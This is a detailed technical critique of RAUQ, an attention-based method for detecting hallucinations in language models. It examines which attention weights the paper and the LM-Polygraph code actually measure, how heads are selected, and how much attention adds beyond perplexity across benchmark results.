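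The attention weights at a position sum to 1, so any weight the previous token loses must go to other tokens. The weight on the second token back changes too little to make up for the loss. If the weights on tokens three to six places back hardly change, most of the remaining lost weight must go to the current token or to tokens more than six places back. In a short answer, most of those distant tokens belong to the prompt.

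Hajji and colleagues call this comparison a limited ablation because it covers one earlier token at a time. They describe the choice of a single head in each layer as purely observational and argue that it may miss useful signals in other heads. In their own experiments, they also averaged attention over all earlier tokens, including the prompt, and over all heads.

A separate experiment by Vazhentsev and colleagues bears more directly on whether the local fall matters. If the signal is a drop from a head's usual level, a detector should benefit from measuring the drop itself. The authors tried three ways of doing so within RAUQ:

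- subtracting the average of the previous five weights from the current one
- subtracting the average of all previous weights in the answer
- dividing the current weight by that average

Each alternative gave better results on some datasets, but none consistently beat the raw weight on average. The paper interprets this as a sign that the absolute weight is already a strong indicator. Another possibility is that much of the useful information comes from attention being generally lower across wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show which reading is right, because an average of the preceding weights is unreliable near the start of an answer, where there are only one or two to average. Many answers in the test datasets are short, and the decisive token may come early.

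### The missing comparison with correct content words

All eight wrong outputs in the table are names, numbers or other content words, or phrases built around them. Many of the surrounding tokens probably repeat the question or serve a grammatical function. In the "falcon" example, Vazhentsev and colleagues note that most of the other tokens are in line with the question. The model has to supply only the object in King Henry's hand. Attention might drop at any token that adds new information, whether true or false.

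The head in the two-layer model described earlier has exceptions at "to" and after "a". A head with the same exceptions would have low previous-token weights at "to" and "cemetery" in the phrase "to a cemetery", even in a true sentence about a funeral. Gemma-2 9B is a far larger model and its heads may behave differently, but the plot alone can't rule out that they have these exceptions.

The right comparison is between wrong content words and correct ones in the same slot. The news report about the London accident mentions a 25-year-old man whom the police arrested. If a summary gave his age correctly, one could compare the weight at "25" with the weight at the invented "15", since both numbers come before "-year-old". In question answering, one could compare the first tokens of correct and wrong names that follow similar wording. Position within the name also matters, because the first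 token follows an ordinary word, while the second token of a long name follows a fragment of the same name.

A stricter test would keep the preceding text identical. One could give the model its own answer up to the word before "falcon", append "falcon" in one run and "gloves" in another, and record the head's weight on the preceding token each time. Any difference would then have to come from the appended word. However, only "falcon" was the model's own choice, so a lower weight at "gloves" might merely reflect an unexpected word. Using cases in which the model gave the two words similar probabilities would reduce this problem.

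No study found so far makes this comparison for previous-token attention. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) compares attention head by head, but between whole responses with and without hallucinations. Its measures include self-attention (the weight a token gives to itself) and attention entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention widely. In most heads of Microsoft's Phi-4, attention entropy hardly separated the two groups. Because the comparison averages over whole responses, differences in the mix of words could affect it, as they could the TruthfulQA averages.

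*Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) tries to find the specific stretch of text that is wrong. It uses three features of each token: the average attention it receives from other tokens, how evenly that attention is spread, and how widely the token spreads its own attention. In the paper's main illustration, the suspicious token "fifty" receives less attention on average than the reliable token "Water". This supports the broader idea that attention differs around errors, but the illustration compares a number with a noun, and none of the three features measures the weight on the preceding token.

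### Correlations across single tokens

More direct evidence comes from Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*. They had Mistral 7B Instruct write biographies of well-known people, then used GPT-4o to split the texts into individual claims and label each one as supported, unsupported or unknown. For every head, the researchers correlated each token's attention weight on the previous token with whether the token belonged to a hallucinated claim.

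Most heads showed a negligible correlation between attention to the preceding token and hallucination. A subset showed moderate correlations, some negative and some positive. Heads with a negative correlation match the reported drop, since they attend less to the preceding token inside hallucinated claims. Heads with a positive correlation attend more to it there. Attention to the preceding token therefore doesn't generally fall during hallucination in this model, although it may in particular heads. The mixed signs would also help explain why averaging over all heads removed the difference in Llama-3.1 8B.

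Shelmanov and colleagues also compared attention to tokens at different distances back. For each distance, they took the largest correlation in any head, ignoring its sign, and found the highest value for the immediately preceding token. This agrees with the comparison of six preceding tokens on TruthfulQA. But because the measure ignores sign, the strongest correlation could in principle belong to a head whose attention rises on wrong tokens.

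Chance is an unlikely explanation for moderate correlations here. Mistral 7B has 1,024 heads, and the biography test set alone contains 2,234 claims. Even with only one independent observation per claim, the largest of 1,024 chance correlations would be about 0.07. A moderate correlation still leaves a great deal of overlap, however. For a yes-or-no label, the ordinary correlation coefficient is

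r = (m₁ − m₀) · √(p(1 − p)) / s

where m₁ is the mean weight inside hallucinated claims, m₀ is the mean elsewhere, p is the share of tokens inside such claims and s is the standard deviation of the weight. If the means are 0.50 and 0.60, p is 0.27 and s is 0.25, then r is −0.18. The typical variation from token to token is two and a half times the difference between the means in this invented case, so the weight at any single token would say little about whether its claim is true.

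The labels also mark whole claims, including words that are correct. If a biography credits a singer with "20 Grammy Awards" and only the number is wrong, "Grammy" and "Awards" are still labeled as hallucinated. A fall of 0.3 only at "20" would average 0.1 over the three words. The correlation could therefore understate a sharp fall at the wrong token, or it could reflect a mild change across the whole claim. It could also arise from the type of word rather than the error. If Mistral gets prizes and dates wrong more often than professions, hallucinated claims will contain more numbers than supported ones.

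The study by Shelmanov and colleagues extends the observation to another model, another kind of text and another way of labelling errors. Six of its twelve authors also worked on RAUQ, so it is not an independent replication.

The correlations were reported alongside UHead, a small transformer trained to detect hallucinations from the language model's internal values without changing its output. For each token, UHead receives the attention weights from every head to a few preceding tokens, along with the highest token probabilities. With two preceding tokens, this comes to 2,048 attention weights per token in Mistral 7B. UHead combines these inputs across the whole text to estimate whether a given claim is a hallucination.

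Shelmanov and colleagues tried windows of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 preceding tokens. Windows of one to five gave the best results, and after tuning they used two tokens for both Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B. They suggest that a short window is enough because UHead is a transformer and can pick up patterns across the whole answer. Each earlier token already has its own attention weights, so a longer window may add little. The results therefore don't show that the relevant patterns span only a few tokens.

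They measured UHead's performance by the area under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags. On the biography test set, a random detector scored 0.29, the best method without training scored 0.50 and UHead scored 0.66. On validation data, the same architecture scored 0.64 with attention weights and probabilities as inputs, 0.58 with the model's hidden states (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) and 0.59 with all three. The researchers attribute the lower scores with hidden states to overfitting, meaning the detector learns details of the training texts that don't carry over to new ones.

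These results are good evidence that attention to nearby tokens contains information about errors. They are weaker evidence that this attention drops on wrong tokens, because UHead is trained and can use heads whose attention rises as easily as heads whose attention falls. UHead can also learn how attention normally differs between types of token, such as names and prepositions, while RAUQ uses the raw weight without adjusting for this.

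## Which attention weight is measured, and in which heads

Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the weight a(i, i−1) in two inconsistent ways. When they define their detector, it is the weight from token i to token i−1. When they compare right and wrong answers, it is the weight on token i−1 "during the generation of" token i. A model that generates one token at a time computes the first weight in the pass that processes token i. It computes the second one pass earlier, when it processes token i−1 to generate token i, so the second is the weight from token i−1 to itself.

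This example reuses the invented weights for "Henry holds a falcon", with "Henry" as the prompt and "holds a falcon" as the answer. Each row of the table represents one pass of the model.

| Pass | Newest token | Its weight on itself | Its weight on the token before | Token produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Henry" | 1.00 | none | "holds" |
| 2 | "holds" | 0.20 | 0.80 | "a" |
| 3 | "a" | 0.10 | 0.75 | "falcon" |
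| 4 | "falcon" | 0.10 | 0.76 | whatever follows |

The weight from "falcon" to "a" is 0.76 and exists only in the fourth pass. During the third pass, which produces "falcon", the newest token is "a", so the weight on "a" is the 0.10 from "a" to itself. The weight that belongs to "falcon" is therefore 0.76 on the previous-token reading and 0.10 on the self-attention reading.

The captions to the plots of individual answers support the previous-token reading, since they describe weights from each generated token to the one before it. The handling of the last token suggests self-attention instead. The average over an answer of N tokens uses N−1 weights, and on the previous-token reading one of them comes from token N. A program normally stops once it has chosen token N, so it would need an extra pass to get that weight, but Vazhentsev and colleagues state that RAUQ needs no additional passes.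 This is weak evidence, because a program could easily leave out the last weight.

### LLM-Check's Attention Score

Vazhentsev and colleagues also compare their weight with the one in an earlier detector, the Attention Score. In *LLM-Check* (2024), Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues compute this score from the attention matrix of the whole text, including both prompt and answer. They use teacher forcing, running the finished text through a model in one pass instead of having the model generate it.

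No token can attend to a later one, so every entry above the diagonal of the matrix is zero. The determinant of such a matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, which are also its eigenvalues. For a head h and a text of m tokens, the logarithm of the determinant is

log a(1, 1) + log a(2, 2) + … + log a(m, m)

The Attention Score for a layer divides this sum by m and averages the result over the layer's H heads:

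Attention Score = (1 / Hm) · Σₕ Σⱼ log aₕ(j, j)

Each a(j, j) is the attention weight from token j to itself, so Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) call these the self-attention terms in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

In the invented example, the diagonal entries are 1.00, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Their product is 0.002, its logarithm is −6.2, and dividing by the four tokens gives a score of −1.55. The calculation doesn't use the weight of 0.76 from "falcon" to "a", so moving all of it to "Henry" wouldn't change the score.

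Vazhentsev and colleagues say that the Attention Score uses only the weights to the previous token, because these are the eigenvalues of the attention matrix. This is correct if "previous token" means the newest token in the text when the model chooses the next one, but not if the weight runs from token i to token i−1. The remark therefore fits the reading in which the score measures each token's attention to itself, although they may simply have misdescribed another group's method.

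### What the code computes

LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty scores, implements RAUQ. Eight of the eleven RAUQ authors also worked on the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues that uses the library. The RAUQ code, *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.rauq*, takes the entries one place to the left of the diagonal in an array named "attention_all". These would be the previous-token weights in an ordinary attention matrix, but the code that fills the array, *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.greedy_probs*, shows that it is not one.

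That code gets its attention weights from Hugging Face's text-generation software, which returns one set for each generated token, according to the *Transformers documentation*. With caching, the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so after the first pass it processes only the newest token. According to a reply in the forum thread *Customizing GenerationMixin to output attentions*, this is why the returned weights cover a single query per step.

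For each step after the first, LM-Polygraph takes the newest token's weights, keeps those on the answer so far and stores them in the row of the token that the step is about to produce. For "holds a falcon", the array looks like this:

| Row | Column "holds" | Column "a" | Column "falcon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "holds" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "a" | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| "falcon" | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0 |

The row for "falcon" contains the attention weights from "a". The entries one place to the left of the diagonal are 0.20 and 0.10, the weights from "holds" and "a" to themselves. The weight from "a" to its predecessor, 0.75, is one place further left. The weight from "falcon" to "a" is not in the array. RAUQ then combines the 0.10 with the probability of "falcon". A separate branch handles models such as Gemma, whose attention output has the same length at every step, and selects the same weights.

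LM-Polygraph's version of the other detector, in *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.attention_score*, takes the main diagonal of an ordinary attention matrix. Both implementations therefore use self-attention weights, although one uses the main diagonal and the other uses the diagonal next to it. The remark about eigenvalues implies this.

When run with caching, the library's RAUQ measures each token's attention to itself. The published experiments probably did too, because the library and the paper use the same range of layers for Llama-3.1 8B. Vazhentsev and colleagues also mention converting the attention output of different models into a common lower-triangular matrix, as the library code does. But the library isn't conclusive evidence, because it differs from the paper in two of the four settings for how much the detector relies on token probability rather than attention. The paper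 also has its own separately released code, which may fill the matrix differently.

### What changes with the reading

On the previous-token reading, the drop at "falcon" comes after the model has chosen the word. It can't have contributed to that choice, though it may affect what the model writes next. On the self-attention reading, the model computes the weight in the same pass that chooses "falcon", so the weight could contribute to the choice, and a program could act on it before showing the word.

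A token's attention weight on itself can't depend on which word the model chooses next. Suppose the model samples two answers that are identical up to "a", then contin one with "falcon" and the other with "dagger". The weight of "a" on itself is the same in both, so it could mark a place where errors are likely but couldn't distinguish the wrong word from the right one. The test of appending "falcon" in one run and "gloves" in another would always show a difference of zero. This doesn't directly affect the published scores, because under greedy decoding each beginning has only one continuation.

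The comparison with correct content words would also need a different control, because a low weight in the row for "falcon" would belong to "a". The head might give articles little self-attention whether or not the next word is correct. Wrong names and numbers would therefore need to be compared with correct ones that follow the same word.

If the token "a" gives less weight to itself, it must give more to earlier tokens, possibly including its own predecessor. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the pattern as a head reducing its focus on preceding tokens, which is nearly the opposite. The extra weight could be going to a sink, since Binkowski and colleagues point out that heavy attention to a sink takes weight away from the diagonal.

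Their comparison of six distances may also be off by one. If it used an array like the library's, the large difference at k = 1 is in each token's attention to itself, and the smaller difference at k = 2 is in its attention to the token immediately before. Attention to the preceding token would still be lower in wrong answers, but by much less than the main result suggests.

A head can't give high weight to both the preceding token and the current token. One that gives the preceding token 0.76 on average has at most 0.24 left on average for the current token. Selecting for high self-attention would pick this head only if every other head in the layer gave the current token even less. If the measured weight is self-attention, uncertainty-aware heads attend to the current token and are not previous-token heads in the usual sense.

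### How RAUQ selects its heads

For each answer, RAUQ selects the head with the highest mean a(i, i−1) over the answer in each layer it uses. If this weight is interpreted as a measure of previous-token attention, the mean is a head's previous-token score for a single answer. In Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ uses 13 layers with 32 heads each, so it selects 13 of 416 heads for each answer.

The rule selects heads without using the correctness of the answer. It favors heads with a high average weight because their weights have more room to fall. But a high average doesn't make a head sensitive to errors. On the previous-token reading, a head as strong as 4.11 in GPT-2 small would be selected in almost any layer, but if its weight never varied, it would carry no information about errors. The rule can work only if the selected heads have high weights that still vary from token to token.

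Selecting the head separately for each answer can also hide a drop in attention. Suppose that in a three-token answer, head A has weights of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.20, with the 0.20 at the wrong token, and head B has weights of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.55. Head B has the higher mean, 0.57 against 0.53, so RAUQ selects it and the drop in head A is left out of the score. In a long answer, one low weight would hardly affect the mean, and head A would still be selected. The effect seems to matter little in practice. When Vazhentsev and colleagues fixed one head per layer for each dataset, the average PRR was 0.394, compared with 0.395 when heads were selected for each answer.

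They also recorded how often RAUQ selected each head on two datasets, WMT14 (sentences to translate into English) and CoQA (questions asked in a conversation). The table gives the head RAUQ selected most often in each layer and the share of answers for which it did so.

| Layer | WMT14: head and share | CoQA: head and share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (87.5%) | 0 (95.2%) |
| 11 | 10 (99.2%) | 10 (76.8%) |
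| 12 | 12 (100%) | 12 (100%) |
| 13 | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) |
| 14 | 19 (84.2%) | 16 (27.0%) |
| 15 | 6 (99.9%) | 6 (95.0%) |
| 16 | 30 (99.7%) | 30 (91.3%) |
| 17 | 12 (83.0%) | 12 (76.7%) |
| 18 | 29 (46.2%) | 29 (54.6%) |
| 19 | 11 (97.2%) | 11 (61.5%) |
| 20 | 3 (99.7%) | 3 (66.0%) |
| 21 | 10 (50.9%) | 10 (74.7%) |
| 22 | 9 (99.3%) | 9 (64.2%) |

In 11 of the 13 layers, the same head is selected most often on both datasets. In layers 12 and 13, the top head in each layer is selected for every answer. Choosing among 32 heads at random would select each one for about 3% of answers, so the selection reflects something stable in the model.

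The choice of head is less stable than Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest. The leading head accounts for more than 90% of answers in 13 of the 26 entries (8 layers on WMT14 and 5 on CoQA), not in most cases as they write. They also write that the three most frequent heads cover more than 90% even in the less consistent layers, but the top three fall short of that in layers 11, 14, 18, 19 and 21 on CoQA and in layer 18 on WMT14. In layer 14 on CoQA, they cover only about 71% (27.0%, 26.5% and 17.1%), and they don't include head 19, which is chosen 84% of the time in that layer on WMT14.

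Answer length may explain part of the gap between the datasets. The experiments limit CoQA answers to 20 tokens and WMT14 translations to 107. With only a few weights per answer, the average is noisier, and two heads with similar averages can easily swap ranks. Sorting the CoQA answers by length would show whether the same head ranks first more consistently in longer answers.

Vazhentsev and colleagues cite the overlap between datasets as support for their finding that certain heads are particularly sensitive to hallucinations. But a head with a strong, steady preference for a nearby position would be selected repeatedly even if every answer were correct. The selection frequencies are good evidence that particular heads have such a preference, but any evidence about errors has to come from comparing the selected heads' weights in right and wrong answers.

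### The heads in the plots

The frequencies also don't include head 25 in layer 29, whose attention weight drops at "falcon", because they cover only layers 10 to 22. The averages over right and wrong answers come from layer 29 and what the paper's text calls the 23rd layer. LM-Polygraph numbers layers from zero. If the paper's numbering starts at one, its 23rd layer is the library's layer 22, the last one the frequencies cover. If it starts at zero, that layer is just outside the range.

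The two plots for Gemma-2 9B match the detector's layer range better than the Llama plots from layers 29 and 30. Gemma-2 9B has 42 layers, and the library selects roughly the middle third, layers 14 to 28, which include the plotted layer 25.

Attention in the late layers of Llama-3.1 8B doesn't seem to be the most useful for detection. Across six datasets, RAUQ's average PRR was 0.32 with layer 30 alone and 0.38 with its usual range of layers. A head can therefore produce a striking plot even if its layer is relatively poor for detection. The published results use the heads in the table above, and Vazhentsev and colleagues show no token-by-token plots for them.

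### Matching them to known previous-token heads

Vazhentsev and colleagues don't independently check whether their selected heads are previous-token heads. They report how often each head is selected but not its average weight in these layers, so a selected head could have a weight of 0.8 or just the highest of 32 low weights. Strong previous-token heads were rare in the smaller models that Xu classified, so some of the 13 layers may contain none.

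The published head numbers allow a direct check. One could run Llama-3.1 8B on ordinary answers and measure the average attention that each of the 32 heads in layer 13 gives to the preceding token and to the current one. Head 28 won every time in that layer on both datasets. If it leads on attention to the preceding token, the experiments used the previous-token reading and the head is at least a candidate for a previous-token head. If it leads only on attention to the current token, they used self-attention. Repeating this for layers 12, 15 and 16, where one head also wins more than 90% of the time on both datasets, would guard against the possibility of one head leading on both averages.

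## An error detector built on the drop, and what attention adds to it

RAUQ calculates one uncertainty score per answer, using the probability of every token and the attention weights of one selected head per layer. The calculation is the same whether a weight runs from a token to its predecessor or from the predecessor to itself, so the detector's results don't depend on which weight Vazhentsev and colleagues measured.

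### How RAUQ computes the score

In each layer, RAUQ goes through the answer from left to right and assigns every token a confidence c. The first token's confidence is its probability. Each later token's confidence mixes its own probability with the confidence of the token before it, scaled by the attention weight:

c(1) = p(1)

c(i) = α · p(i) + (1 − α) · a(i) · c(i−1)

Here a(i) is short for a(i, i−1) in the selected head, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the token's own probability counts. The layer's score for an answer of N tokens is the mean negative logarithm of the confidences:

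u = −[log c(1) + log c(2) + … + log c(N)] / N

RAUQ does this for each layer in roughly the middle third of the model and keeps the highest score. The code in LM-Polygraph also adds 1 to every score, which doesn't change the ranking of answers.

If α is 1, the attention term vanishes and u is the perplexity score. If α is 0, only the first token's probability counts, and everything after it depends on attention. Vazhentsev and colleagues chose α using Llama-3.1 8B on a small set of examples from outside the test tasks, and kept it fixed across models and datasets. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the usual value is 0.2.

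The table applies the formula to an invented three-token answer, once with the attention weight steady at 0.6 and once with it falling to 0.1 at the last token.

| Token | Probability | Confidence, weight 0.6 throughout | Confidence, weight 0.1 at token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.404 | 0.167 |
| Score u | | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The last confidence in the steady case is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.592 = 0.404. In the case with the fall, it is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.592 = 0.167. The perplexity score is 0.28 in both cases because the probabilities are the same.

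A fall in attention can matter more here than a fall in probability. If the third token's probability were zero and the attention weight stayed at 0.6, the token's confidence would still be 0.284, while the perplexity score would be infinite. RAUQ therefore reduces the effect of a single improbable token, which helps when the token is just an unusual word choice but hurts when it is the error.

RAUQ carries confidence forward, so a low-confidence token also lowers the confidence of the tokens after it, but this effect fades quickly. Suppose the invented answer continues with tokens of probability 0.9 and weight 0.6. The gap between the two cases is 0.237 at the third token, 0.114 at the fourth and 0.055 at the fifth, because each step multiplies it by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A doubtful name at the start of a long answer therefore has almost no effect on the confidence of tokens ten places later,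 even if they all depend on it.

### Level and drop in the formula

If p and a stay constant, the confidence settles at the value for which c(i) equals c(i−1):

c = α · p / [1 − (1 − α) · a]

With α = 0.2 and a probability of 1 for every token, c settles at 0.385 if the weight is 0.6 and at 0.263 if it is 0.3. A model that is completely certain of every token thus gets a higher uncertainty score in the second case, although no weight has dropped anywhere. Taking the logarithm makes the two ingredients easier to see:

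−log c = −log p + log[1 − (1 − α) · a] − log α

In a long answer with steady values, the score is the sum of the perplexity score, a term for the general level of attention, and a constant. Lowering the attention level from 0.6 to 0.3 adds 0.38 to the score, as much as lowering the probability of every token from 1 to 0.68.

A drop at one token adds far less to the score. In a twenty-token answer where the confidence c has settled at 0.385, a fall in one weight from 0.6 to 0 lowers c to 0.2 at that token. The confidence recovers over the next few tokens, and the drop adds about 0.06 to the score. Lowering all the weights from 0.60 to 0.56 raises the score by the same amount. Except in the shortest answers, RAUQ's formula responds mainly to the average weight, although plots of sharp local drops inspired the method.

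The score also depends on answer length. The first token has no attention term, so its confidence is p(1), and later confidences decline towards the settled value. With a probability of 1 and an attention weight of 0.6 throughout, a three-token answer scores 0.34 and a twenty-token answer 0.85. Taking the mean removes this effect only among long answers. In a dataset of short answers, RAUQ tends to rate longer ones as more uncertain even if their probabilities and attention weights are no lower.

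### Results on twelve datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on about 19,000 items from twelve datasets. Seven contain questions: TruthfulQA, SciQ (science), MMLU (multiple choice), TriviaQA, CoQA (conversations), MedQUAD (medicine) and GSM8k (arithmetic word problems). XSum, SamSum and CNN/DailyMail cover summarization of news reports and dialogues, and two WMT datasets cover translation into English from French and German. The researchers graded MMLU and GSM8k by accuracy, the translations with COMET, an automatic quality score, and everything else with AlignScore.

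On Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ had a mean PRR of 0.413. The next best of fifteen other methods was the perplexity score, with 0.370. The best method that samples several answers reached 0.285. RAUQ's margin over perplexity varied between models, with 0.422 against 0.385 on Gemma-2 9B, 0.351 against 0.326 on Falcon-3 10B and 0.335 against 0.331 on Qwen-2.5 7B. The average AUROC over these four models was 0.716 for RAUQ and 0.710 for perplexity.

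The gain is uneven across types of dataset, so the next table averages the published PRR values over the four models separately for each type. It also includes a third score, sequence probability, which adds up the negative log probabilities of the tokens instead of averaging them, so long answers look more uncertain.

| Datasets | RAUQ | Perplexity score | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
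| SciQ | 0.490 | 0.255 | 0.493 |
| Six other question sets | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.321 |
| Three summary sets | 0.304 | 0.307 | 0.240 |
| Two translation sets | 0.457 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| All twelve | 0.380 | 0.353 | 0.323 |

RAUQ is no better than perplexity on summaries or on six of the seven question sets combined. SciQ, the seventh, accounts for about 70% of RAUQ's total advantage. Without SciQ, RAUQ would fall slightly behind perplexity on Qwen and Falcon. On SciQ, RAUQ only matches sequence probability, which doesn't use attention.

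RAUQ's gains are most consistent in translation, where it beats perplexity in seven of the eight combinations of model and translation set and loses by 0.002 in the other, Qwen with WMT14. But COMET measures overall translation quality, so a clumsy sentence with every fact intact can score badly. The gain is therefore in detecting poor output rather than false output.

The 2025 version of the paper gave a much larger lead, with 0.400 for RAUQ and 0.188 for perplexity on Llama-3.1 8B. Each method's scores on the nine question and translation sets are the same in both versions, so the change comes entirely from the summaries, where perplexity went from −0.31 to 0.42 and RAUQ from 0.38 to 0.43. The likely reason is a change in grading, because the revised version states that AlignScore compares each summary with its source document, while the earlier one mentions only a comparison with the reference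 answer. A summary can differ from the reference in many ways without stating anything false.

The earlier version also set α to 0 for summaries. The confidence of token i is then p(1) multiplied by every attention weight up to that point, so it shrinks with each token. With a constant weight of 0.6 and a first token of probability 1, a ten-token summary scores 2.3 and a forty-token summary scores 10.0. Such a detector ranks summaries largely by length. On those three datasets, the original lead may have had little to do with how attention behaves at errors.

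### Smaller, larger and instruction-tuned models

The researchers also tested five more models, for a total of nine. Three of the five are base models, namely SmolLM-2 with 360 million parameters, Llama-3.2 with 1 billion and Llama-3.1 with 70 billion. On these three, RAUQ had a mean PRR of 0.401 across the three types of task, compared with 0.385 for the next best method and 0.358 for perplexity. The small models did very poorly on MMLU, GSM8k and MedQUAD, so the researchers excluded those datasets for them.

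At 70 billion parameters, RAUQ tied with perplexity on summaries (0.245) and beat it on translation by a wide margin (0.457 against 0.335) and on questions by a smaller one (0.360 against 0.323). The paper's text ranks RAUQ second on questions, but eight other methods have higher published scores, including plain sequence probability at 0.364. The study included only one large model, so it is hard to tell whether attention becomes less useful as models grow.

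The last two models, Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B, were trained to follow instructions. For these, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the token's probability with a measure based on entropy, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities. In the library's version, p(i) becomes the largest possible entropy minus the entropy at that token. This variant reached a mean PRR of 0.379, compared with 0.365 for the average entropy alone.

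With α set to 0.9, RAUQ gives attention very little weight. Lowering the attention level from 0.6 to 0.3 adds 0.03 to the score, compared with 0.38 when α is 0.2. On GPT-OSS 20B, RAUQ beat entropy alone by 0.007 on questions and 0.016 on summaries, but scored 0.007 lower on translation. The gains were larger on Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct, at 0.032 on questions and 0.027 on translation, so even this small weight on attention seems to help somewhat. But most of the detector's success on instruction-tuned models, which are the kind most people use, comes from entropy.

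The claim that RAUQ needs no tuning for each model also needs qualifying, because its setting depends on the kind of model. With probabilities, it uses 0.2 for base models and 0.6 for instruction-tuned models. With entropy, it uses 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. Users don't have to find a value for every dataset, but they do have to know whether the model is base or instruction-tuned.

### Taking the formula apart

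Vazhentsev and colleagues tested what attention contributes by removing or rearranging parts of the formula and running each version on Llama-3.1 8B. The table also includes the perplexity score for comparison. The attention-only version is a modified Attention Score, the mean log weight of the selected heads over the answer.

| Confidence of token i | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.144 |
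| p(i) · a(i) | 0.322 |
| α · p(i) + (1 − α) · c(i−1), no attention | 0.330 |
| p(i), the perplexity score | 0.370 |
| α · p(i) + (1 − α) · a(i), no recursion | 0.388 |
| α · p(i) + (1 − α) · a(i) · p(i−1) | 0.399 |
| α · p(i) + (1 − α) · a(i) · c(i−1), RAUQ | 0.413 |

Attention alone carries some information about answer quality, but much less than probability does. Its score ranges from 0.414 on MMLU, where an answer has at most three tokens, to worse than chance on SamSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. On the nine question and translation sets, the original Attention Score averages 0.051. Restricting it to the answer's own tokens raises the average to 0.090, and also using only the selected heads raises it to 0.140. The full RAUQ averages 0.408 on the same sets.

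Multiplying the probability by the weight works worse than using the probability alone. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score is the perplexity score plus the mean negative log weight. Before averaging, a single weight of 0.01 adds 4.6, as much as a token with a probability of 1%. A low weight has less effect in RAUQ's formula, because the confidence never falls below α · p(i). Attention therefore improves on perplexity only if the formula limits the weight's influence.

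A fair estimate is that attention adds at most 0.043 to the mean PRR on Llama-3.1 8B, and about half of that comes from SciQ. The recursive formula reaches 0.413 with attention. Without attention, it reaches 0.370 at α = 1, where it is the same as the perplexity score, and 0.330 at α = 0.2. The 0.083 drop to 0.330 overstates what attention adds, because without attention an α of 0.2 makes c a slow running average in which each token's probability counts for only a fifth. Someone who had no attention weights would choose α = 1.

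Most other design choices matter less. Taking the median over the layers instead of the maximum gives a mean PRR of 0.412, and taking the mean gives 0.404. On six datasets, using all 32 layers lowered the average from 0.380 to 0.377, while using only what the paper calls the 22nd layer raised it to 0.385. The only damaging change is summing the log confidences instead of averaging them, which gives a mean PRR of 0.198.

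### Is it the drop that helps?

RAUQ has a mean PRR of 0.413 when it uses the raw attention weight. The three versions that instead measure the drop from the head's usual level do worse on average. Subtracting the average of the last five weights gives 0.366, subtracting the average since the start of the answer gives 0.361, and dividing by that average gives 0.289.

The raw weight's higher average comes from the translations and two of the summary sets. On the seven question sets, the five-token version of the drop scored 0.398 and the raw weight 0.397. The largest difference is on CNN/DailyMail, where the raw weight scored 0.452 and the drop 0.096. Those two scores may not be comparable, because RAUQ itself scored only 0.157 and 0.189 on CNN/DailyMail in two other experiments with the same model, which suggests that the setup changed at some point. Without this dataset, the average gap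 between the raw weight and the drop shrinks from 0.047 to 0.020.

CNN/DailyMail also accounts for most of the variation in RAUQ's own average, which is 0.413 in the main results but 0.395 and 0.388 elsewhere. Without it, the three averages are 0.410, 0.414 and 0.409. RAUQ's average over the other eleven datasets is therefore quite stable, even though its scores on individual datasets change by several hundredths.

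One drop version compares the current attention weight with the average weight since the start of the answer. In the published formula, that average includes the current weight. At the second token there is only one weight to average, so the difference is zero, and at the third token it is half the difference between the two weights. This version therefore cancels most of the attention signal in short answers, but it still scored 0.483 on SciQ, far above perplexity's 0.244 and close to RAUQ's 0.506.

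If the attention term is near zero, the confidence of every token after the first is about 0.2 · p(i). The score is then the perplexity score plus 1.61 · (N − 1)/N, where 1.61 is the logarithm of 5. This adds 0.80 to the score of a two-token answer and 1.45 to that of a ten-token answer, whatever the attention weights are. Much of the improvement on SciQ could therefore come from a mild penalty on longer answers, which would also explain why sequence probability does so well there. But a heavy penalty doesn't work, because summing RAUQ's log confidences, which made length dominate the score, gave a PRR of only 0.202 on SciQ. Length would therefore have to be helping in combination with probability.

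One control would be to run RAUQ with every attention weight replaced by the same constant, such as 0.6. This version would keep the recursion and length penalty but have no information from attention. If it did as well as RAUQ on SciQ, attention would not be responsible for the gain. Shuffling the weights among answers would test the same thing while preserving their spread.

In the closest published experiment, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the attention weights in RAUQ with matrices computed by Layer Integrated Gradients. This method estimates how much each part of a layer contributes to the model's output by adding up gradients as the input changes gradually from a neutral starting point to its real value. They applied it to the layer that combines the heads' outputs and divided the result into as many segments as there are heads. The mean PRR on seven question and translation datasets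 was 0.440, compared with 0.444 for the attention weights.

They conclude that RAUQ could work on models without ordinary attention. Gradients may well capture the same dependence on nearby tokens that attention does. But a loss of only 0.004 would also be expected if the exact values hardly mattered as long as they were below 1. Testing a constant in their place would distinguish the two explanations here as well.

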